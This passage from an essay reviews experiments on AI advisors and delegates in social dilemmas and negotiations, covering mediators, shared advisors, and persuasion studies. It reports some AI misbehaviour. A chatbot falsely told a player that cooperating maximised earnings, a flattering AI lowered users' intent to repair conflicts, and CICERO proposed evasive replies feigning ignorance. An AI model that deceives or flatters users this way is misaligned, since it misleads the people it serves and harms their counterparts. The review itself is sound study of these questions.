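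Even the advice that people followed didn't clearly raise their payoffs. Players averaged 5.39 without recommendations, and none of the differences in average payoff between the four schemes was statistically significant. The schemes also required players to reason about probabilities, and one of the paper's referees suggested that people obeyed the first two partly because the arithmetic was easier. An AI advisor could do the arithmetic for its users and explain why following the advice is in their interest, so its users might obey more often than players who saw a recommendation without any argument for it.

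### Mediators that act for the players

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a more powerful kind of third party, a mediator that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It can't force anyone to take part, but it follows a plan that it has announced in advance. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, gives a plan for the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. In the running dilemma, the user's payoffs are then:

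| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects | Counterpart delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User cooperates** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **User defects** | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| **User delegates** | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Delegating is never worse for the user than defecting, and it gains her 3 if her counterpart delegates too. A loyal advisor with no concern for the counterpart can therefore recommend delegating, even if the advisor's forecast is poor.

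Mediators can also stop groups of players from gaining by breaking away together. In symmetric games, where every player faces the same choices and payoffs, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and stop any group of up to *k* players from gaining this way if the number of players is divisible by *k*! (1 × 2 × … × *k*). With six players, for example, this works against any group of up to three.

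An ordinary advisor can't copy this, because its users keep the final decision. The mediator succeeds because the players give it up.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mediators in four social dilemmas played by six language models, each told to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% without any help and about 70% when they could delegate to a mediator. Each model proposed a plan for the mediator, and the models then voted on which to use. The weakest model, GPT-4o, averaged only 24% with a mediator, partly because it sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models gradually replaced the others, the average rose to 100%. The players were programs told to be selfish, so the experiment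 doesn't show how readily people would hand over their decisions.

### One advisor on both sides of a negotiation

The policy view is hardest to apply when the same system advises both the seller who would accept $60 and the buyer who would pay $100. The company that runs the system could discover this only by comparing private conversations, and even then it might not recognise that the two people were describing the same sale.

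Suppose the advisor does know that the buyer would pay up to $100. It shouldn't tell the seller this, but keeping the limit secret and telling the seller to hold out for $99 would harm the buyer almost as much. Confidentiality therefore has to restrict how the advisor uses information as well as what it reveals. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) include both restrictions in their definition of an information fiduciary, a third party to whom each side can safely disclose sensitive facts.

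The advisor could instead keep the two conversations separate and serve each user loyally. This protects their secrets, but it can hurt them both. If the advisor persuades the seller to insist on $90 and the buyer to insist on $70, they lose a deal worth a combined $40 to them.

An advisor with a policy of steering both sides to the middle would suggest $80, and each would gain $20. In the earlier example, where the seller demanded $90 and the buyer walked away one time in four, the seller gained $22.50 on average and the buyer $7.50. Someone who is equally often a buyer and a seller would average $15 that way and $20 under the advisor's policy. This is a good argument to offer people who trade second-hand furniture, but a poor one for a landlord, who will always be on the same side and can expect to gain $2.50 less each time under the policy.

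Any price between $82.50 and $92.50 would leave both sides better off than they were in that example. At $85, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $15. The advisor can justify steering them away from a failed deal by pointing out that both gain, but it can't justify choosing $85 over $90 that way, because every extra dollar for one of its users comes from the other.

Users who know the policy can also exploit it. If the advisor proposes the midpoint of the limits they report, the seller can claim that she needs at least $75 and raise the proposed price to $87.50. If the buyer also claims that he can't pay more than $70, the advisor will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

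Yang and Nyarko avoid much of this problem by bringing in the advisor only after the two sides have made a deal, an approach that Raiffa proposed in 1985. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain hides her deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. After they agree on a price, she can reveal the deadline to the advisor at little risk. The advisor then proposes a revised agreement, which replaces the first only if both sides accept it.

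In one experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. For half of the pairs, after they had reached a deal, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and drafted a new agreement.

Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, and the other 10 pairs kept their original deals. The new agreement left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms that the pairs had rarely discussed, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People who had the advisor rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

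Some of that difference may come from the interviewer's attention or the appeal of an offer presented as good for both sides, since the other pairs had no interview. The researchers also measured how satisfied people felt, not what the added terms were worth to them. And they had told participants not to see the bonus as a competition with each other, which probably made it easier to be open. Older systems that suggested improvements after a deal did much worse. In one study of 163 pairs with inefficient deals, only 21 reached a better one. Those systems relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and made the two sides reopen the talks themselves.

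Current models seem to find efficient deals easily once they have the facts. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models had to divide resources such as food, water and firewood between two groups of campers. Frontier models that could see both sides' needs found the best split in every run. When they negotiated with an ordinary teammate, they found it in 84% of runs. With a teammate who pushed, used guilt and threatened to walk away, they met all the criteria for success in only 14%, although their deals captured 95% of the possible joint value on average. If an advisor shared by several players gave way like this, it would favour whichever of them pressed it harder.

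The company that runs the advisor may also have its own interests. Yang and Nyarko describe a dispute among legal scholars about whether a digital platform can be a fiduciary. Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company's duty to its shareholders conflicts with loyalty to its users. Andrew Tuch replies that fiduciary law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think Khan and Pozen's objection has less force for an advisor that serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. But a company that earned a commission on completed sales would gain from steering both users to a deal even when one of them should walk away.

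## Does AI advice make people more or less cooperative?

The four views lead an advisor to recommend different things in a social dilemma, which matters only if people act on the advice, and they often do. In experiments, AI advice has made people more or less cooperative depending mainly on what the AI recommended, and recent models recommend very different things. In two experiments, it was also easier to talk people out of cooperating or being honest than to talk them into it.

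Changing one person's mind can have a large effect on someone else. Suppose half of the counterparts in the running dilemma cooperate. If an advisor persuades a user to defect, the user gains 1.5 on average and her counterpart loses 4.5.

### Advice between people

Human advice has no single effect on cooperation either. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher studied it with a trust game in *Trust and trustworthiness in games* (2006). In this game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Each generation of players left written advice for the next. Senders who got advice sent less money, but receivers who got it were more trustworthy.

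Ananish Chaudhuri, Sara Graziano and Pushkar Maitra (2006) ran a similar experiment with a public goods game and varied who received the advice. Contributions were highest when the experimenter read the advice aloud, so that all the players knew the others had heard it too. Many people will contribute if they expect others to, and public advice gives them a reason to expect it. This fits the fourth view, but only if users know the common advisor's policy, and most people consult an AI in private.

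### Human and AI advice compared

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, compared advice from people with advice from a chatbot in three games that strangers played once. An appendix to the paper's 2024 version gives the rules. A first group of players wrote at least three sentences of advice on each game for later players, who could read either this advice or a chatbot's.

In the first game, the stag hunt, each player can take a guaranteed 50 tokens or try for 100. If both try, each gets 100, but a player who tries alone gets nothing. In the public goods game, two players have 100 tokens each, and whatever they contribute grows by half before they split it equally. For each token contributed, the giver loses a quarter of a token and the other player gains three quarters. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split 100 tokens with someone who has no say.

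Both AI and human advice made players more prosocial, but human advice had a larger effect. Babin and Chauhan report that with human advice, the probability of choosing the joint option in the stag hunt rose by 14%, contributions to the public good by 19%, and giving in the dictator game by 8%. People's advice was more specific and appealed more to norms, while the chatbot guided players through the reasoning and wrote about risk and strategy. The 2024 abstract mentioned only the advantage of human advice and suggested that the AI's limited empathy might explain it. Someone who read only the abstract could conclude that AI advice made people selfish, which the published paper did not find.

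In the stag hunt, trying for the joint payoff is the best response when the other player is more than 50% likely to do the same. The game therefore isn't a social dilemma, and an advisor loyal to a selfish user could recommend cooperating. The public goods and dictator games better test whether advice can get people to give something up, and their results are encouraging for the third view, in which the advisor weighs everyone's interests.

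In at least one version of the experiment, players chose which kind of advice to read. Those who chose human advice may have already been more generous, which would exaggerate the advantage of human advice. The stakes were also small, at one cent per token, and the chatbot's advice dates from 2024 or earlier.

### Chatbots with instructions to take a side

In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) used the payoffs of the running dilemma. An earlier study had found that 50.6% of players cooperate at these payoffs. The researchers recruited 500 people in the US, who each played once against a real person. About 400 first had four minutes to talk to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all but eight of them did so. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote cooperating in some conversations and defecting in others. All the players with a chatbot knew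 that their counterpart had the same one. Some also knew which choice it was promoting, and that their counterpart knew this too.

Among players who did not know about the instruction, the chatbot that promoted defecting reduced cooperation, but the one that promoted cooperating had no clear effect on choices. Both chatbots changed what these players expected the counterpart to do. Players who knew about the instruction shifted their choices and expectations in the direction the chatbot promoted, although the researchers had predicted that they would ignore it. These are early results from a conference presentation and need confirmation.

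The asymmetry may arise because a chatbot that promotes defecting can correctly tell a player that defecting earns her more whatever the other player does. A chatbot that promotes cooperating has to appeal to something besides her own payoff, or mislead her. When one participant asked for the best strategy to win, this chatbot replied that cooperating would maximise the player's potential earnings, which is false. An advisor that followed the second view's limits couldn't say this. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an honest case for cooperating would work, such as telling the player what her partner loses if she defects.

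Players may have listened to a chatbot they knew to be biased because they knew their counterparts were also hearing arguments for cooperating. This gave them some reason to expect cooperation, and many people want to do what the other player does. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) supports this. In its prisoner's dilemma, players expected cooperation and cooperated in nearly half of all cases, and expected defection and defected in about a quarter. Cases where they expected cooperation but defected were much rarer. A common advisor can raise cooperation among players like these by changing what they expect of each other, but it can't do this among selfish players.

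*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found a similar asymmetry for honesty. As in Köbis and colleagues' experiments on delegation, participants could earn more by misreporting a die roll. Before reporting, they read advice from either a person or an early language model. Advice to lie made them more dishonest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. Human and AI advice had similar effects, and telling participants which they were reading made no difference.

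People who are tempted to lie may welcome advice to lie because it gives them an excuse, but see nothing to gain from advice to be honest. If so, an advisor can do more good by refusing to recommend lies than by recommending honesty. This supports the second view, that an advisor should refuse but not preach.

More recent chatbots can persuade people in either direction. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund were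 significantly less persuasive than the chatbot.

The investor's choice affected only herself, so this was not a social dilemma. But the result weakens an argument for both the first and third views, that the user is free to reject advice she disagrees with. If people follow advice to choose a plainly worse investment, telling them that the advisor gives some weight to the counterpart's interests may not protect them much.

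In Babin and Chauhan's games, by contrast, human advice worked better than AI advice. Their participants read a fixed text, while the investors could talk to the chatbot. An AI may well be more persuasive when it can answer a person's objections.

### When only one player has an assistant

*The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which only one player had an AI assistant and both players knew who had it. The assistant was a chatbot running on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and was not instructed to promote either choice. The researchers analysed the decisions of 484 people, 188 of whom played a prisoner's dilemma and the rest a trust game.

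In the prisoner's dilemma, 28% of the assisted players cooperated, compared with 48% of players in the same role in pairs without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that assistance had not changed cooperation. But the experiment had only 50 assisted players, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The 48% figure probably makes the effect look too large. Both roles in a prisoner's dilemma are the same, but in the pairs without AI, only 36% of players in the other role cooperated. Across both roles, about 42% of players in those pairs cooperated, so the gap is 14 points rather than 20. Assisted players followed the AI's suggestion 63% of the time. The result is weak evidence that AI advice reduces cooperation.

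In the trust game, an investor could settle for 10 points each or trust the receiver, who then chose between 15 points each and taking 30 for himself.

| Who had the assistant | Investors who trusted | Receivers who shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 46% | 45% |
| The investor | 38% | 68% |
| The receiver | 56% | 57% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and each row's figure for receivers comes from only 19 to 28 people. Less trust can be good advice for the investor, because trusting earns her more on average only if more than two thirds of receivers share, and without AI fewer than half did. An advisor loyal to her would have told her to take the 10 points. The receiver's decision is a clearer test of selfish advice, because he earns twice as much by taking everything. Yet receivers with an assistant shared slightly more often than those in pairs without AI.

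### What newer models recommend

The models in these cooperation experiments are now old. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested two that were in use in spring 2026, although newer ones have since come out. They asked each model 100 times what to do in a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player has 20 tokens. A token she keeps is worth one coin to her, and a token she contributes pays 0.4 coins to each of the four players.

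ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of the 100 runs. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54. Contributing a token costs the user 0.6 coins and gives the others 1.2, so under the third view an advisor should recommend it if λ, the weight on the others' welfare, is above 1/2. ChatGPT's advice nearly always matched a λ below 1/2 and Gemini's fell on both sides, though presumably neither company chose a value for λ.

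If all four players separately asked Gemini the same question, its inconsistent advice could leave them with unequal earnings. A player told to give everything would earn about 21 coins on average, while one told to keep everything would earn about 33. If Gemini told all four to give everything, each would earn 32.

Atella-Suri and Kube also tried a weakest-link game, in which each player divides 20 hours between a private project and a group project. Each hour on the private project earns the player one coin. The group project pays every player 1.6 coins for each hour worked by whoever worked on it least. If everyone spends all 20 hours on the group project, each earns 32 coins, while a player who spends none on it is guaranteed 20 coins. ChatGPT recommended spending 0 hours on the group project in 81 runs, and Gemini recommended spending all 20 in 95 runs.

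Gemini's advice is good for a selfish user if the others are also using Gemini. The chance that it would tell all three others to work 20 hours is about 86%, so she would expect at least 27 coins by working 20 hours too. But if one of the others asks ChatGPT and works no hours, she and the other two Gemini users get nothing. ChatGPT's answer is the safe one, which the guarantee rule would select. In a game like this, the fourth view's argument also applies across companies, because advisors that each give defensible advice can still fail their users by giving different advice.

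Tests that give a model only the payoffs cover just part of an advisor's job, because users also describe the people they are dealing with, and models may differ in how they judge those people. Pires, Samson and Ghebreab (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked models to judge people who had cooperated or refused to cooperate with others. The models largely agreed when judging behavior toward someone with a good reputation, but they disagreed about whether it is good to cooperate with someone who has a bad one. Even the same model could give different judgments.

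These judgments matter because people often cooperate to protect their reputations. If refusing to help a known defector damages a person's reputation, people have less reason to avoid defecting. Pires and colleagues simulated populations that adopted the models' judgments and found that differences between models could substantially change how common cooperation became. Prompts could also change the judgments, especially if they gave the model a goal. A developer could therefore influence cooperation without telling the model what to recommend in a dilemma.

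Atella-Suri and Kube cite work by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, who found that advanced models tend to underestimate how selfish people are and overestimate how altruistic they are. An advisor with this bias would expect too many counterparts to cooperate. This would not harm a selfish user in a one-shot dilemma, who should defect anyway, but it would mislead a user who wants to cooperate only with people who cooperate back.

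### Advice that flatters the user

An AI can also make people less cooperative by telling them they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied personal conflicts rather than games with fixed payoffs. Participants either read an AI's response to a hypothetical conflict or discussed a conflict with an AI in a live chat. In both settings, some participants got a flattering AI and others a non-flattering one. Those with the flattering AI rated their willingness to take steps to repair the relationship 28% lower in the hypothetical cases and 10% lower after the live chats. The smaller figure is the better guide to ordinary use, though both figures reflect what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

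The flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This may explain the effect, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis and did not test it separately.

The first view is consistent with this, because even a loyal advisor has to consider the other person's side to forecast their response. If a user wants to keep a friend, an advisor that talks her out of apologising has served her badly. Yet the participants trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model to please users could therefore get better ratings for an advisor that harms both the user and the people around her.

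### How counterparts react

Advice can change a game even for someone who never receives any. For the largest experiment on this, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,552 people. In the main part, 2,905 of them played five games in pairs. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the money, so it was a delegate rather than an advisor. In some versions of the experiment, the other player made two choices, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

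| Choice by the player without AI | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Chose the joint option in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

People were less cooperative and less generous when ChatGPT decided on another person's behalf, even though that person would bear the loss. It made no difference if the person had first answered seven questions so that ChatGPT could act on their preferences. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that these reactions would lower average payoffs by about 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

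In another version, players didn't know whether their partner or ChatGPT was deciding. They behaved much as they did towards a person, although they expected many partners to delegate to ChatGPT. Partners delegated 41% of the time when they could do so secretly and 38% when the other player would know.

In Atella-Suri and Kube's study of AI advice, by contrast, participants cooperated less when told that others in their group might use it. Before the public goods game, the researchers told some of their 241 participants that nobody in the group was allowed to use AI, and told others that they couldn't use it themselves but some members of their group might. Those told that nobody could use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average, and the others contributed 7.39, 22% less. In the weakest-link game, average effort was 12.62 hours when nobody could use AI and 10.40 when others might. The researchers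 had expected effort to be higher when others might use AI, because they thought it would help those people see the benefit of working together.

Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI, and thought that others would consider a smaller contribution acceptable. A third group, who could use AI themselves, contributed 7.06 tokens, about the same as those who only knew that others might use it. Most of the drop may therefore come from believing that AI is involved rather than from its advice. But Atella-Suri and Kube varied only whether people were allowed to use AI, not whether they used it.

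It isn't clear why uncertainty reduced cooperation in Bonn but not in the larger experiment. People may have learned to expect more selfish advice by 2026, or may react differently in groups of four than in pairs. The difference could also be due to chance. The fall in contributions had a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect will be a decrease. On a two-sided test, it would probably not have been significant at the usual threshold.

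In the prisoner's dilemma, unassisted players in the experiment by Shen and colleagues also viewed their assisted counterparts more negatively, rating them 0.69 for competitiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, while assisted players rated their unassisted counterparts 0.56. The unassisted players still cooperated about as often as players in pairs without AI (34% compared with 36%).

Two recent experiments in which people played with an AI, rather than with someone who used one, suggest that distrust isn't inevitable. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, 236 people played a public goods game in groups that included a bot. Cooperation didn't differ significantly between those told the bot was an AI and those told it was a human. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. They cooperated with the AI 49%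 of the time without communication and 84% when they could chat with it before the first round. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated with it no less than others did with a human. The AI usually started by cooperating and rarely defected first, so they had good reason to trust it.

These reactions matter on every view, including the first. Suppose a counterpart's chance of cooperating falls from 56% to 49% because he learns that an AI is involved, as it did when ChatGPT took over the decision. In the running dilemma, this lowers the user's average payoff by 0.28 if she cooperates and by 0.35 if she defects. A loyal advisor might therefore suggest that she not mention the AI. Under the second view, she could keep quiet, just as a seller may keep her reservation price secret, but the advisor could not help her deny using an AI if he asked. If advisors had a reputation for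 recommending cooperation, she might have no reason to hide that she had consulted one. A company whose model advises millions of people could create that reputation, though no single user could.

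## Does one bargainer's AI advice help or harm the others?

Persuading someone to defect in a social dilemma always leaves the other players worse off. But in bargaining, neither side gains anything until both agree, so good advice to one side can also help the other. In the main experiment on this question, giving everyone in a group an AI advisor made little difference to the group's total gains, while giving everyone an AI delegate may have raised them slightly. When one side has a better delegate, however, that side tends to get better prices at the other's expense.

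### One sale with different advice

The seller in the earlier example would accept as little as $60, and the buyer would pay up to $100. Without advice they settle at $80, and each gains $20. If the buyer's advisor tells him to insist on $70 and the seller accepts, the advice just moves $10 from her to him.

However, the seller may refuse. The buyer's average gain from insisting on $70 is $30 times the chance that she accepts, so a loyal advisor recommends insisting whenever that chance is above two thirds. If the chance is 70%, this advice raises his average gain from $20 to $21 and lowers hers from $20 to $7.

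The risk of losing the deal is greater when both sides have advisors. Suppose each side can either be flexible or insist on a price $10 better for itself than $80, which is $70 for the buyer and $90 for the seller. If only one side insists, the other accepts its price. Each cell in the table gives the buyer's gain and then the seller's.

| | Seller is flexible | Seller insists on $90 |
|---|---|---|
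| **Buyer is flexible** | $20, $20 | $10, $30 |
| **Buyer insists on $70** | $30, $10 | $0, $0 |

This is a game of chicken, in which a common advisor could coordinate the two sides with private recommendations. Separate advisors have to guess what the other side will do. If the seller insists 40% of the time, the buyer averages $18 by insisting and $16 by being flexible, so his advisor tells him to insist. The seller then averages $6, instead of the $24 she would average if the buyer were flexible. If the seller insists more than half the time, the buyer does better by being flexible. Two loyal advisors with accurate forecasts would therefore not both recommend insisting every time. But if each expects the other side to give way, both will recommend insisting, and their users will lose the whole $40.

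Advice can also help both sides by adding something else to the deal. Suppose the buyer would pay an extra $12 to have the item delivered this week, and delivery would cost the seller $4. If they agree on $88 including delivery, each gains $24 instead of $20.

Bargainers often overlook such terms. In a study by Yang and Nyarko, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. Only 20 of the 158 pairs' own agreements contained any term besides the price, and most of those terms just restated the price or who would own the domain. Yang and Nyarko also cite a review of 32 studies in which about one agreement in five missed an outcome that both sides would have preferred on some issue.

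An advisor hears from only one side, but it can ask the buyer what else he cares about. Once the buyer and seller have agreed on $80, the buyer can offer to pay extra for delivery, because the seller can no longer use the buyer's hurry to raise the price.

### Trading chips with an advisor, a coach or a delegate

Zhu and colleagues tested whether AI help increases a group's total gains. Eighty-one groups of three played a game in which they traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and each group's score was its total gains divided by the largest total possible with its chips.

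Every group played three games in random order, one each with an advisor, a coach and a delegate. All three players in a game had the same kind of help, and each could ignore it on any turn. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions written for this game. In simulations where it played all three roles, groups scored 0.595.

Zhu and colleagues compared their groups with groups of people without AI, who had scored 0.537 in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). People in that study preferred cautious trades that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip, which limited their gains.

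| Help available | Change in group score | p-value | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.888 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.506 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted none of the three. People therefore preferred the advisor by a wide margin, although only the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains. The delegate's estimated effect is an improvement of about 16% over the baseline, but its p-value rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. With a standard error of 0.040, the advisor's effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 0.07 to a gain of about 0.08, so the experiment can't rule out that advisors help as much as delegates appear to.

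The baseline is another reason for caution, because it comes from an earlier study. That study used the same game and recruited and paid people in the same way, but its 72 groups played at a different time, and its participants may have differed from those in the later study. The comparison between the advisor and the delegate doesn't have this problem, because the same people used both. Groups scored an estimated 0.078 higher with the delegate than with the advisor.

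### Why the delegate games went better

Zhu and colleagues think people dilute good advice. In the advisor games, players asked for help with only 55% of their offers. They sent 71% of the suggested offers unchanged, and when they edited one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Players with a coach changed their draft offers after only about 30% of its comments. The delegate's offers went straight to the other players.

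The figures for individual trades suggest that this is only a small part of the explanation.

| Who wrote the accepted offer | Advisor games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| AI, or a player with AI help | 158 trades, average joint gain 3.20 | 160 trades, average joint gain 3.29 |
| A player alone | 157 trades, average joint gain 2.68 | 186 trades, average joint gain 3.11 |

The advisor games had about as many offers made with AI help as the delegate games, and those offers were nearly as good. Multiplying the number of trades by their average gain shows that almost nine tenths of the difference in total gains came from offers that players wrote without the AI, so editing the AI's suggestions can't have made those offers worse.

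Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' bolder offers led everyone else to trade better. But players in the advisor games saw about as many good AI-assisted offers, and their own offers didn't improve. Some of the difference may be due to chance or to which turns people chose to play themselves.

The time limit may also have put the advisor at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. A player with an advisor then had to read its suggestion, judge it and perhaps change it before time ran out, while a player who delegated had nothing left to do. Someone who consults an advisor the evening before a salary negotiation has hours to think about its suggestions and ask questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful an advisor would be to her.

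### Whether the other players gained

Unassisted players in the delegate games gained an average of 0.218 of the group's maximum, 21.6% more than the baseline average of 0.179 in the earlier study. They also gained slightly more than the players who used the delegate, who averaged 0.201. The increase over the baseline is the most encouraging result for counterparts. If the effect is real, an AI that makes good offers for one player can help the people who receive them.

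The evidence for this effect is weak, with a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. The "unassisted" players chose not to use the delegate for their offers, so they may have been better bargainers to begin with. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that players who ignored the advisor did no better than the baseline. Players also counted as unassisted if they wrote all their own offers but let the AI decide whether to accept other people's.

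Players also couldn't tell which offers came from an AI. The researchers warn that the benefit might disappear if players could tell, because they might become suspicious and turn down good trades. The experiments by Dvorak and colleagues support this concern, since people made lower offers in the ultimatum game when they knew ChatGPT would decide for the other player.

All three players had the same tool, so the experiment shows what happens when a whole group gets access to an AI. It can't show what happens to two players when only the third has one. It provides some evidence that delegates can enrich their users without exploiting everyone else, but the rules helped prevent exploitation because both sides had to accept a trade. A player could still lose out if the other two made a trade that she would have wanted.

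### Advice in a game where gains come from others

In the board game Diplomacy, helping one player is much more likely to hurt another. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Once all the centres have been claimed, a player can gain one only by taking it from someone else. Allies can both gain, but only at the expense of the remaining players.

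*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that CICERO, a Meta AI system that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English, averaged more than twice the score of the human players in an online league. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned CICERO into an advisor. They recruited 41 people for 12 games, each with two to five human players. On every turn, the software randomly gave each person advice on moves, messages, both or neither.

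Players mostly rejected the advice.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Even so, players did best on turns when they had both kinds of advice. Having no advice was associated with a small loss (a coefficient of about −0.05 supply centres per turn), and having only message advice was also associated with worse results. Novices seemed to benefit most. With both kinds of advice, they were eliminated in only one of five games and finished the other four with more centres than they started with. Gu and colleagues suggest that people can learn from advice without following it.

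These estimates are rough because they come from only 12 games, and the researchers did not measure who lost when an advised player gained. But a novice who would normally have been eliminated and instead gains territory must have taken it from someone. People may disagree about whether that is bad, since advice also gives a beginner a fairer chance against experts, which is one argument for a loyal advisor.

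The advice also tended to be more aggressive than its users. When a player showed interest in an alliance, the advisor sometimes recommended moves that the prospective ally would consider hostile. In one game, a player captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. The advisor suggested evasive replies that feigned ignorance. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for military support instead, and kept Warsaw. CICERO's recommendations were based on playing to win and could not account for a user willing to give up some territory for a lasting partnership.

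### When one side has a better delegate

Most evidence on unequal AI in bargaining is about AI delegates. Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use them to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI delegates buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The delegates then negotiated without checking back with them, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The researchers also ran two parallel markets that didn't determine who got the goods. In these, they randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

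The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are large, since the average price was about $20, but they only move money between buyer and seller, as lowering a price from $80 to $70 does. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. This doesn't show that the better model increased the total, because some of those deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same items.

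People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People who can't see a disadvantage can hardly correct it or decide to pay for a better model because of it.

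In a Stanford study of retail negotiations, buyers whose AI delegates were weaker than the sellers' paid only about 2% more than when the two were equally capable. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes a larger overpayment, in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but the delegate bought one for $900 because that was a discount on the usual price of $1,000. An advisor could have recommended the same purchase, but the buyer could have refused.

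A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of its gains than the model's capability. The split depended most on how patient each delegate was instructed to be. In Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues' *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), delegates who knew the other side's preferences described them accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. They often made concessions without getting enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

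### The instructions people give their delegates

Two people can also get different results from the same model because they instruct it differently. In *Agentic Interactions*, by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines the problem more broadly, as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in their quality and number. A cheap AI can therefore narrow the gap between a tenant and a landlord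 only if the landlord doesn't have a much better one.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of instructions, a tournament in which 278 people wrote prompts for AI delegates, which then played 180,098 negotiations against each other. Some negotiations were only about a price, such as the price of a chair. Others, about a job or a rental contract, covered several issues, so each side could concede on one to gain on another. A language model scored how warm and how dominant each prompt was.

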